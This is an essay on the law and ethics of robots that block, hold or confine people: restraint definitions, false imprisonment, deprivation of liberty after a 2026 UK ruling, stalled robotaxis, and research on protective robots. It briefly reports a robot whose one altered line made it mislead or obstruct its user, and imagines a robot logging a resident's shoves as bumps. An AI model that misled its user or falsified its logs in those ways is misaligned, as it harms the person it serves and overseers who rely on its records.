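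The *Physical Restraints Fact Sheet* (2019) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for residents, sets out the narrower definition used in American nursing homes. A device or method is a physical restraint if it is attached or adjacent to the resident's body, restricts freedom of movement or normal access to the body, and "cannot be removed easily by the resident". "Easily" means that the resident can take it off on purpose in the same way that the staff put it on. This is a legal form of the way-out test, and the answer depends on the resident. A belt with a stiff buckle, for example, is a restraint only for residents who cannot easily undo it.

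CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, tells its inspectors to judge whether a device is a restraint by its effect, even if the nursing home has recorded that it is not one. Bed sheets count as a restraint if they are tucked in so tightly that the resident cannot get up. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by calling a robot's grip a "steadying mode".

### False imprisonment

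These rules cover patients and people in care, but the law of false imprisonment protects everyone. False imprisonment is essentially confining someone within some boundary without lawful authority. In English and American law it is a civil wrong, and a victim can claim damages without having been injured.

Confinement requires a complete boundary. In *Bird v Jones*, an English case of 1845, organisers fenced off part of the footway on Hammersmith Bridge for people watching a boat race. A man climbed in and wanted to walk on, but two policemen stopped him and told him he could go back the way he came. The court held that this was not imprisonment, since blocking one direction leaves a person free to take another. Similarly, a robot blocking the basement door of a house does not confine a person who can still leave by the other doors.

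The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, adds that a way out does not count if the person doesn't know about it or would risk injury by using it, as with a third-floor window.

English and American law disagree about whether the woman who slept through ten hours locked in was imprisoned. The House of Lords said in *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988) that a person can be imprisoned without knowing it. Under the *Restatement*, the person must have known of the confinement or been harmed by it. On the English view, people have liberty even when they aren't using it. This seems to suit people with dementia better, since they may not notice a locked door or may forget it by morning. The American rule would give the least protection to the people least able to complain.

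Under the *Restatement*, false imprisonment also requires an intent to confine someone. If a robot gets stuck in a doorway because its software crashes, the manufacturer may have been negligent, but it hasn't falsely imprisoned anyone.

### Deprivation of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows people to be deprived of liberty only in listed circumstances and by a procedure laid down in law. Anyone detained must be able to have a court review the detention quickly. The article is directed at the state, so it applies more readily to a hospital, or to care that a council arranges, than to a robot that the woman's daughter buys. Confinement in the daughter's house could still lead to a claim for false imprisonment.

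In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court adopted an "acid test": a person who could not decide where to live was deprived of liberty if she was under "continuous supervision and control" and "not free to leave". The court unanimously overruled that decision on 2 June 2026 in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Courts must now look at the person's concrete situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and the way staff apply them. No single factor is decisive. Depriving someone of liberty differs from restricting her movement only in degree, and in borderline cases judges should compare her situation with a prison cell.

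The rule on consent also changed. A person who lacks the legal capacity to choose her care can still give valid consent to it if she understands her situation well enough to know and show whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer that she consents.

Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026) gives the example of an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia who lives behind a keypad door, has staff watching her around the clock and goes out only with them. She calls the home "my place" and has never tried to leave. Until June this arrangement counted as depriving her of her liberty, but it may well no longer do so.

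The old test produced more applications than the system could handle. Applications in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the next year and about 300,000 a year by 2022–23, with a backlog of more than 120,000. Much of this effort went on people who were content where they were. But The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards’* reports that the charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". Without a formal finding, people in restrictive homes may lose independent reviews and advocates. The charities have a point about quiet residents, since someone who has given up trying to leave looks much like someone who never wanted to go out.

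Early cases show how the new test works. According to Solicitors Journal's *Re AR*, a judge found that a 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities and autism was not deprived of liberty, although staff supervised him continuously, limited his trips out and physically redirected him when necessary. The judge found that the restrictions protected him and helped him take part in daily life. By contrast, in the case behind Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *P’s objections to early evening curfew are “compelling” evidence* (2026), one person's objections to a curfew were strong evidence of a deprivation of liberty. The project, which observes court hearings, complains that judges often reveal too little about how they reach these decisions.

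The change makes it harder for a machine to tell whether it is depriving someone of liberty. Software could have checked the old test fairly easily, since a robot that follows a woman all day and turns her back at the front door supervises her continuously and keeps her from leaving. The new test depends largely on how she responds. The health department's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), lists trying to leave and pushing staff away as forms of objection. Shoving the robot every evening is presumably also evidence of objection, but the robot would lose that evidence if it logged each shove as a bump against furniture.

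The Mental Capacity Act permits some restraint, but under section 4A (reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s4A*) it does not authorise anyone to deprive a person of liberty, with exceptions such as carrying out a court's decision. Sharkey and Sharkey were referring to this kind of legal procedure when they warned that a robot which keeps an old person out of certain places could amount to "imprisonment in the home without trial".

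### Hard cases

The table applies all four tests to cases near the line. The woman is the same throughout.

| Case | Can someone undo it quickly? | Is injury likely? | Whose movement is limited? | Can she leave or overpower it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot stands in the basement doorway, and the other doors are open | Yes | No, unless she tries to squeeze past | Hers, in one direction | Yes, by another door | Blocking, though probably restraint under the English Act |
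| A robot stops in the only doorway of the bathroom while she is inside | Yes, if someone else is at home | Not at first | The robot's, and therefore hers | Only if the wheels give way | Confinement if the brakes are locked |
| A door stays locked for five minutes | The lock, but not the five minutes | No, unless there is a fire | Hers | No | Brief confinement |
| Her driverless taxi halts at the kerb | Yes | No | The car's | Yes, by the door | An ordinary stop |
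| Her driverless taxi halts in the middle lane of a fast road | Only when someone moves the car | Yes, if she gets out | The car's, and therefore hers | The door opens, but onto traffic | Confinement in effect |
| Her exoskeleton locks at the knees | Only slowly, or she falls | Yes | Hers, directly | Depends on her strength and the straps | Physical restraint |

The legal definitions classify the five-minute lock differently. It is restraint under the English Act because it restricts her movement. It can be false imprisonment, since even a short confinement is enough, though a court would award little for it. It is probably not a deprivation of liberty, because the European Court of Human Rights looks for confinement in a restricted space "for a material period of time". If the robot locked the door because a lorry was reversing up the drive, the lock is still confinement, but the reason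 bears on whether it was justified.

Restraint is harder to identify when a person is wearing the robot than when the robot is gripping her. If the wearer of a supportive exoskeleton stumbles, its knee may lock and save her from a fall. For the first second or two, the lock does what she would want. If it then stays locked, she can't sit down or climb a step, and with her legs straight she may not be able to reach the straps at her shins. Although nobody has touched her and the exoskeleton has only stopped moving, it is now a restraint under the nursing-home definition, because it is attached to her, limits her movement and can't be removed easily.

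Suddenly unlocking the device's knee joints would drop the wearer. The lock is therefore reversible only if the device has the power to bend her knees slowly and lower her onto a chair, or if dampers in the joints let her sink slowly without power. A strong wearer could bend the joints against the motors, but designers can't rely on the people most likely to need the device being strong enough to do so.

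### When a stop becomes confinement

The exoskeleton, the taxi in the middle lane and the robot in the bathroom doorway each limit only their own movement, as in any stop, but the person can move only if the machine does.

This has already happened to passengers in Wuhan. One evening at the end of March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped because of what police called a system malfunction, according to AP. One passenger saw a message on the car's screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the emergency button and was told that staff were on their way, then found that the door would open and got out. Others were afraid to leave because their car had stopped in a middle lane, according to a longer version of the story on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station.

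Insurance Journal (2026) reports that one man stayed in his car for an hour because he couldn't get out safely in the traffic. He called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a place where he could leave it. Another passenger, quoted by the Australian magazine Information Age, began calling customer service at nine. She or he was still stuck on an overpass among dump trucks after half past ten, when the company cancelled the order.

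Every one of these cars responded in the way robot safety treats as safe. The same malfunction produced an ordinary stop for the passenger who walked away and something close to an hour's detention for the man in traffic. Police reported no injuries, though a journalist posted a video of a crash, so the harm test detects little. The reversibility test does no better, because someone eventually drove the man's car away but he still lost the hour. The two cases differ in whether the person could leave. Nobody meant to keep the man there, so it was probably not false imprisonment.

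The distinction also explains a dispute over a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. IBTimes UK's *Passengers Say They Were Trapped In Driverless Taxi Stopped Mid-Street* quotes the company's reply that the riders had pressed the "pull over" button, that the car had stopped beside a pavement on a road with a limit of 30 miles an hour, and that they could have left safely at any time. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes the place as a ramp to a fast road. If Waymo is right about the place, the passengers were free to go as long as they knew how to open the door. The company told reporters that the first pull on the handle unlocks the door and the second opens it. Someone who pulls once, feels the door hold and sees traffic outside will reasonably conclude that she is locked in, and under the American rule on exits, a way out doesn't count if she doesn't know about it.

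A car can also confine a passenger by failing to stop. Fortune (2025) describes how Mike Johns's Waymo circled a car park while he had a flight to catch. "I can't get out of the car," he told a support agent, who spoke to him through the car's speakers but could do little to make it stop. A protective stop would have ended his confinement, whereas such a stop confined the man in Wuhan.

A minimal risk condition for a car with people in it should therefore include a way out. The car should stop beside a pavement if it still can, and its door should open on the first pull once it is at rest. If the car has to stop in traffic, somebody has to come for the passenger. In Wuhan the screen showed a five-minute wait, and a company that makes such a promise needs enough staff to keep it when a hundred cars stop at once.

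## The dispute over machines that block or hold people

The law can establish that a robot's grip counts as restraint, but it can't settle whether anyone should build a robot that grips people to protect them. Noel and Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield raised that question about robots that look after children in their 2010 paper *The crying shame of robot nannies*. They extended it to old people in their 2012 chapter with the basement stairs example.

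### The Sharkeys' argument

The argument starts from what parents will pay for. A childcare robot saves parents no time if they have to watch through its camera all day, so manufacturers will want it to supervise the child by itself. It would need a map of dangerous places in the home and software that detects risky behaviour, such as climbing on furniture to jump. At first it might only warn the child, but a robot that can predict a danger can also act on the prediction. It could take matches out of the child's hand, move between the child and a fire, or hold the child back from what Sharkey and Sharkey call a "dangerous or naughty action", which goes beyond safety when the action is only naughty.

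Sharkey and Sharkey admit that some cases favour the robot. If a child is about to run into heavy traffic and a robot can stop her, it is hard to argue that it shouldn't. In the 2012 chapter, they add that a person steering the robot by remote control would be irresponsible not to stop her. But when nobody is steering, the robot's software has to determine what is dangerous, and they do not trust it to do so. It might take doughnuts from a child to keep him from becoming obese, or a bottle from an old woman in case she gets drunk and falls. Programmers can write rules for the dangers they foresee, but they will never foresee enough of them. Restraint could therefore become "a slippery slope toward authoritarian robotics", ending with a robot that keeps an old person out of parts of her own home without the legal procedures that bind human carers.

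The chapter treats safety as one duty among several. The surest way to keep anyone safe would be to use a straitjacket and a padded room, but nobody would accept that for an ordinary old person. The Sharkeys use the example of a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives to show that the right response depends on who needs protecting. If an old person opens the drawer, a carer should not leap on her. If doctors have diagnosed severe suicidal tendencies, holding her back may be a duty. If she has dementia but is well enough to live at home, even a warning may be irritating and out of place. If a small child opens the drawer, the carer should take the knives away. A camera would record much the same scene each time, so the carer's choice depends on what people already know about the person.

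### Error or authority

The Sharkeys worry that such a robot may be wrong about the danger, and that it may have no right to use force even when it judges the danger correctly. Better sensing would reduce only the first problem.

Their doughnut example belongs mostly to the second, although they present it as a problem of trusting the robot's sensors. A robot that takes the doughnut has recognised it correctly and may also be right about the child's weight. The problem is that a programmer has classed weight gain as a danger that justifies force, and the child's parents may disagree.

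| Case | What better sensing would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs toward a busy road | Grabbing a child who was going to stop at the kerb | Very little |
| A child piles up blocks under a window | Missing that the blocks lead to the window handle | How much climbing a child should be free to try |
| A child eats doughnuts | Hardly anything | Whether his weight is the robot's business |
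| An old woman opens a bottle of wine | Overestimating how much she has drunk | Whether she may choose to risk a fall |
| A robot locks her bedroom every night | Locking it on nights when she would have slept | Who authorised the lock, and who can review it |

When a robot holds a child back from the road, the question of authority hardly arises. A stranger who pulls a child back from a lorry needs nobody's permission, the grip lasts a few seconds, and the parents can judge it afterwards. The remaining concern is error. As an invented example, suppose a child runs toward the kerb 1,000 times in a year and would run into the road twice. A robot that catches her both times but also grabs her on 2% of the harmless runs makes about 20 needless grabs a year. If better software cuts that rate to 0.1%, it makes about one. Many parents would accept even 20, provided the robot did not hurt her.

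The bedroom lock, by contrast, lasts for hours and recurs every night, so there is plenty of time for one person to decide whether to use it and for another to review the decision. Better sensing does not justify skipping either step.

A robot also differs from the stranger in who answers for its mistakes. The stranger can explain himself on the pavement, but the robot's programmers made their choice months earlier. The same choice runs in every home that has the robot, so if they were wrong about doughnuts, the mistake could be repeated in 10,000 kitchens.

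*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, classifies the Sharkeys' warning about restraint as a concern about handing authority to the robot. In the passage it quotes, a robot gently stops an old person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard, a milder example than the one about traffic.

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) examines what residents, relatives and others want from such robots. All the groups put a resident's autonomy above care. If a resident refuses to go to a therapy session, the robot may encourage her but must accept the refusal. One relative said it should "motivate but not decide". But missing a therapy session is a small loss. When safety was at stake, at least one participant put safety first, and the study advises designers to look for ways to protect residents without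 making them feel disempowered.

### Replies to the Sharkeys

In *Sunny uplands or slippery slopes?*, Prescott (2013) objects to slippery-slope arguments about care robots. Such an argument works only if each step is likely to lead to the next. Even if each falling tree has a 90% chance of knocking down its neighbour, only ten trees come down on average, and the chance that a whole row of 50 falls is less than 1%.

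Prescott was answering fears that robots would leave old people isolated and damage children's attachments, so he did not test the slippery slope toward restraint. A robot might go down that slope in only four steps, from warning people to taking things away, then to blocking people, then to holding them in emergencies, and finally to holding them over everyday risks. If each step has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the robot reaches the last 66% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it does so 6% of the time. The argument therefore depends on how likely each step is, which nobody has measured.

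Prescott also lists "defeaters", things that can stop a slide. Robots will probably work alongside human staff for a long time, and old people can vote and will object to bad care. For restraint, another defeater is the law that already binds carers, at least in hospitals and care homes where inspectors visit, though it is weaker in private homes. He adds that refusing robots has drawbacks and that human care can be bad too, citing a report by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission on abuse and neglect. In a European survey, 60% of people wanted to ban robots from the care of children, old people and disabled people.

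The computer scientist Joanna Bryson expects the law to hold manufacturers back. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, she predicts that no company will want to be liable for harm to children, so companies will sell these robots as toys or monitors, with disclaimers. She says a responsible adult will still have to be close enough to deal with emergencies. She gives the example of wheeled baby walkers, which regulators banned after a few parents left the top of the stairs unblocked and their children fell.

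Bryson was also writing about psychological harm, but her reasoning applies even better to holding people. If a robot's grip breaks a wrist, the family will blame the manufacturer. Far fewer people will blame it if the robot fails to prevent a fall. A cautious company will therefore leave out the gripping function, which stops the slide toward authoritarian robots early but also means that no robot will grab the child at the road.

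Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied to their commentators in the same issue of the journal with *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*. They were disappointed that few had taken up physical safety, but they did not return to restraint in their reply either. They defended their focus on extreme cases as an engineer's method of loading a system until it breaks and then working backwards to find where the trouble began.

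They did accept one commentator's account of how robots could take over childcare by stealth. Parents begin with good intentions and strict limits, then relax the limits because they work long hours. Restraint could spread in a similar way. A family that bought a robot to give warnings might switch on its blocking function after the first fall and its holding function after the second. Each decision would be understandable, but no one would ever have to decide whether the woman should lose her freedom.

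### A robot that heads others off

While this debate went on, engineers in Bristol built a robot that intervenes. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, gave a small mobile robot a program that simulates what will happen next, and a second robot stood in for a person. The program works like this:

1. It simulates each of the robot's possible moves, such as standing still or turning left, together with the expected movement of the "person".
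2. It checks whether either of them would collide with something or fall into a hole.
3. If the "person" is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot makes a move that is safe for itself and carries on with its task.
4. If not, the robot makes the move that leaves the "person" least unsafe, even if it risks a collision.

The hole was a square marked on the floor, and the researchers told the robot where it was. The "person" could not detect the hole and drove straight toward it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's own account, reports that in every run the robot left its route and came close enough to trigger the "person's" collision avoidance, which made it turn away.

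The team then added a second "person" heading for the hole at about the same time. In 33 runs, the robot saved only one 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. The robot clearly had time to save one, but it sometimes started toward one, detected the other and switched, until it was too late to save either. Winfield calls this dithering.

The robot saved 22 of the 66 "people". If it had picked one of the two at the start of each trial and kept going, it would have saved at least 33. The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing because they thought ethicists should write it. But a coin toss would have been enough, without any theory of whose life matters more, as long as the robot stuck to the result.

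The experiment tests only part of what a robot in a home would have to do. The "person" was always heading for the hole, so the robot could not raise a false alarm. The "person" also turned away from obstacles every time, but the woman at the basement door may push past the robot or trip over it.

In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (2017), Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, then master's students in Bergen, simulated a robot and a person on a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of them covered in lava. The robot had no information about where the person was going, only the direction the person was facing and the distance to the nearest lava. It stepped in when that distance fell to six tiles. The robot could save the person, but it still tried to stop the person when the researchers moved the person's goal so that the route never touched the lava.

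A single lava tile in the middle of the grid has 84 of the other 224 tiles within six steps. Cutting the distance to four steps reduces that to 40, but gives the robot less time to get in the way.

Their robot followed Asimov's fictional first law, which does not count lost freedom as harm, so it had no reason to hold back. Alvarez and colleagues point out that such a robot could protect its owners by never letting them leave the house, or by frightening them into staying in. Asimov's second law, that robots must obey orders, would not help, because the first law overrides it. If the woman said "Let me through", the robot would treat her words as an order to let her come to harm. This would be authoritarian robotics even if the robot sensed everything correctly. The expected-cost rule avoids it by counting the cost of needless blocking.

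### One changed line

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the simulation method for humanoid robots. Their design predicts and judges the robot's possible actions, and it includes a part meant to explain the robot's choices to people. Those explanations would help anyone who later had to review a case in which the robot restrained someone.

A year later the same researchers warned against relying on the method. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) had one robot play a guessing game on behalf of a person, with two buttons on the floor, while a second robot that knew the right answer helped it. If the player walked toward the wrong button, the helper waved its arms to point out the other. The researchers then changed only the line of code that scores how desirable an outcome is. With one version of that line, the helper took the reward for itself and got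 in the player's way, and with another it pointed the player to the wrong button.

This bears on Prescott's demand for a plausible chain of steps. The software for a robot that blocks people for their own good is very similar to the software for one that blocks them for somebody else's. A manufacturer, a relative or a hacker could make the change without building a new machine, though the experiment does not show that anyone will. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that the risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into robots whose mistakes could hurt people, such as driverless cars.

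One safeguard they suggest is to prevent users from changing the robot's ethical settings. The woman then could not tell the robot how much she would mind being held, and it would have to rely on the manufacturer's guess. A compromise would be to let her lower the robot's readiness to use force below the factory setting, but never raise it above that.

### Force against an attacker

Most of the evidence on whether people accept force by robots concerns a different situation, in which a robot defends a victim from an attacker. For *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) surveyed 304 people in Japan and 307 in the United States, and analysed 299 and 249 responses respectively after removing incomplete or careless ones. Participants watched eight animated clips of a defender stopping an attack, each eight seconds long. The defender was a human, a humanoid robot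 or a driverless car, and used a push, a move to disarm the attacker, or a gun. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they accepted the defender's action.

People in Japan and the United States were most accepting of a robot that used non-lethal force against a lethal attack. They were least accepting of a driverless car acting as defender and of a robot using lethal force. The car's rating in Japan was the only average below the neutral midpoint. Americans were more accepting of lethal force by a robot than the Japanese were. When a human and a humanoid robot used the same push to defend someone, the Japanese preferred the human, while Americans showed no significant preference.

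The American results need some caution, because the researchers discarded nearly a fifth of the answers and over two thirds of the participants were men, who tend to favour force more than women do. The clips also made it obvious who the attacker was, and the robot was never wrong. The survey therefore measured only whether people would grant a robot the authority to use force when they had no reason to fear a mistake, and most would.

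Other evidence is less favourable to robots that act alone. Cooney and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted that machines can make fewer errors but still felt safer with a robot under remote human control. *Trust in Robot Self-Defense* (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2023) also found that people would prefer a competent, remotely operated robot that tries to help.

*Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) examined whether such a robot would work. In the study, 150 men, mostly students, each played an attacker for five minutes in a virtual copy of a school. Robots tried to hinder the attackers in four of the five groups of 30.

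| What the robots did | Simulated victims, on average |
|---|---|
| No robots | 35.2 |
| Raced to get in front of the attacker | 32.1 |
| The same, with lights and a siren | 29.2 |
| The same, with lights, a siren and smoke | 18.8 |
| Followed five metres behind, with lights, a siren and smoke | 24.8 |

The most effective combination cut the number of victims by 46.6%. Getting in the way without lights, siren or smoke cut it by only about 9%, which could have been due to chance. Winfield's robot had turned its "person" away every time, but that "person" always avoided obstacles, whereas someone determined to get past a robot usually can.

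The simulated robots also had better information than real ones would, since they always had the attacker's location and their sensors never failed. The risks McClurg lists include false alarms, pupils setting the robots off for fun and robots obstructing the emergency services. The study did not examine whether parents or pupils would want such robots in a school.

Even strong public support for robots that stop attackers would be little evidence of support for a robot that grips the woman at the stairs. That robot would be using force on the person it is meant to protect, who has done nothing wrong, rather than pushing away the person who caused the danger.

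### A standard from self-defence law

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) proposes that designers take the law of self-defence into account. The two main conditions in American law are that the defender reasonably believes physical harm is imminent and that the response is proportionate to the threat. The belief can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong.

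Zhu and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who defend themselves against robots. In one of their examples, a robot quietly follows someone home at night at a distance its software treats as polite, then speeds up to pass. In another, a robot tries to stay in the middle of a person's view so that she can see it clearly, and blocks her view of the bus numbers. Neither robot is meant to cause harm, but a frightened person could be justified in hitting it. Since a robot is property with no right to protect itself, the person may even be justified in destroying it. Zhu and colleagues want robot companies to say publicly that a person's safety always comes before the robot's.

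This matters for any robot that blocks or holds people. If the woman does not recognise the robot gripping her wrist, she has good reason to believe it is attacking her. She may lawfully fight it, and the danger would increase if the robot responded by tightening its grip.

Zhu and colleagues leave robots that protect people to future work, and expect the law to give such robots less latitude than it gives humans. Self-defence law does not directly cover the stairs case, because there is no attacker, but its two conditions are still useful. Harm must be imminent, which rules out locking her in every night because she might fall one day. The response must be proportionate, which rules out seizing a child's arm over a doughnut. The idea of a reasonable belief also lets courts judge a robot's mistakes by the evidence it had at the time instead of by the outcome.

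### What each side would allow

The strictest position allows a robot to warn people and call for help, but never to block or hold them. The relative who wanted a robot to motivate and not decide comes close to this view, and if Bryson is right about liability, the market would too. Vanderelst and Winfield's doubts lend it some support, although their altered robot misled the player just by pointing. If a robot may only warn and call for help, the child at the road depends on the nearest adult, who may be indoors.

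A middle position allows a robot to block a person's path as long as she can get round it and so is not confined. Winfield's robot blocked in this way. In a house, a robot that gives way to a steady push would probably still deter someone who had chosen the wrong door. Blocking would do little on an open pavement, where a child can get round a robot in one step.

The most permissive position allows a robot to hold someone briefly in an emergency. Cooney and colleagues set conditions for robots that defend victims, and most of them also apply here. The threat must be imminent and impossible to handle without force, intervening must be likely to do less harm than not intervening, and the robot must have enough confidence in its own abilities. The Sharkeys would probably accept this for the child in front of a lorry, but they would not accept it for an old woman whom a robot turns back every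 evening, unless a proper legal procedure had allowed it.

People would have to authorize such a robot beforehand to act on named dangers, such as the road, and take over once it has acted, because an operator could not approve each action in time. A child who starts four metres from the road and runs at three metres a second reaches it in 1.3 seconds, before an operator could look at the picture. McClurg's robots would start only when a school alarm or emergency staff activated them. In a story by Cooney and colleagues set in 2044, a caretaker robot pushes an attacker away and holds him on its own, and then the police take control of it remotely.

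If nobody takes over, a robot that has pulled a child back from the kerb should move between her and the road and then let go. Holding her until someone answered the phone would turn the rescue into confinement.
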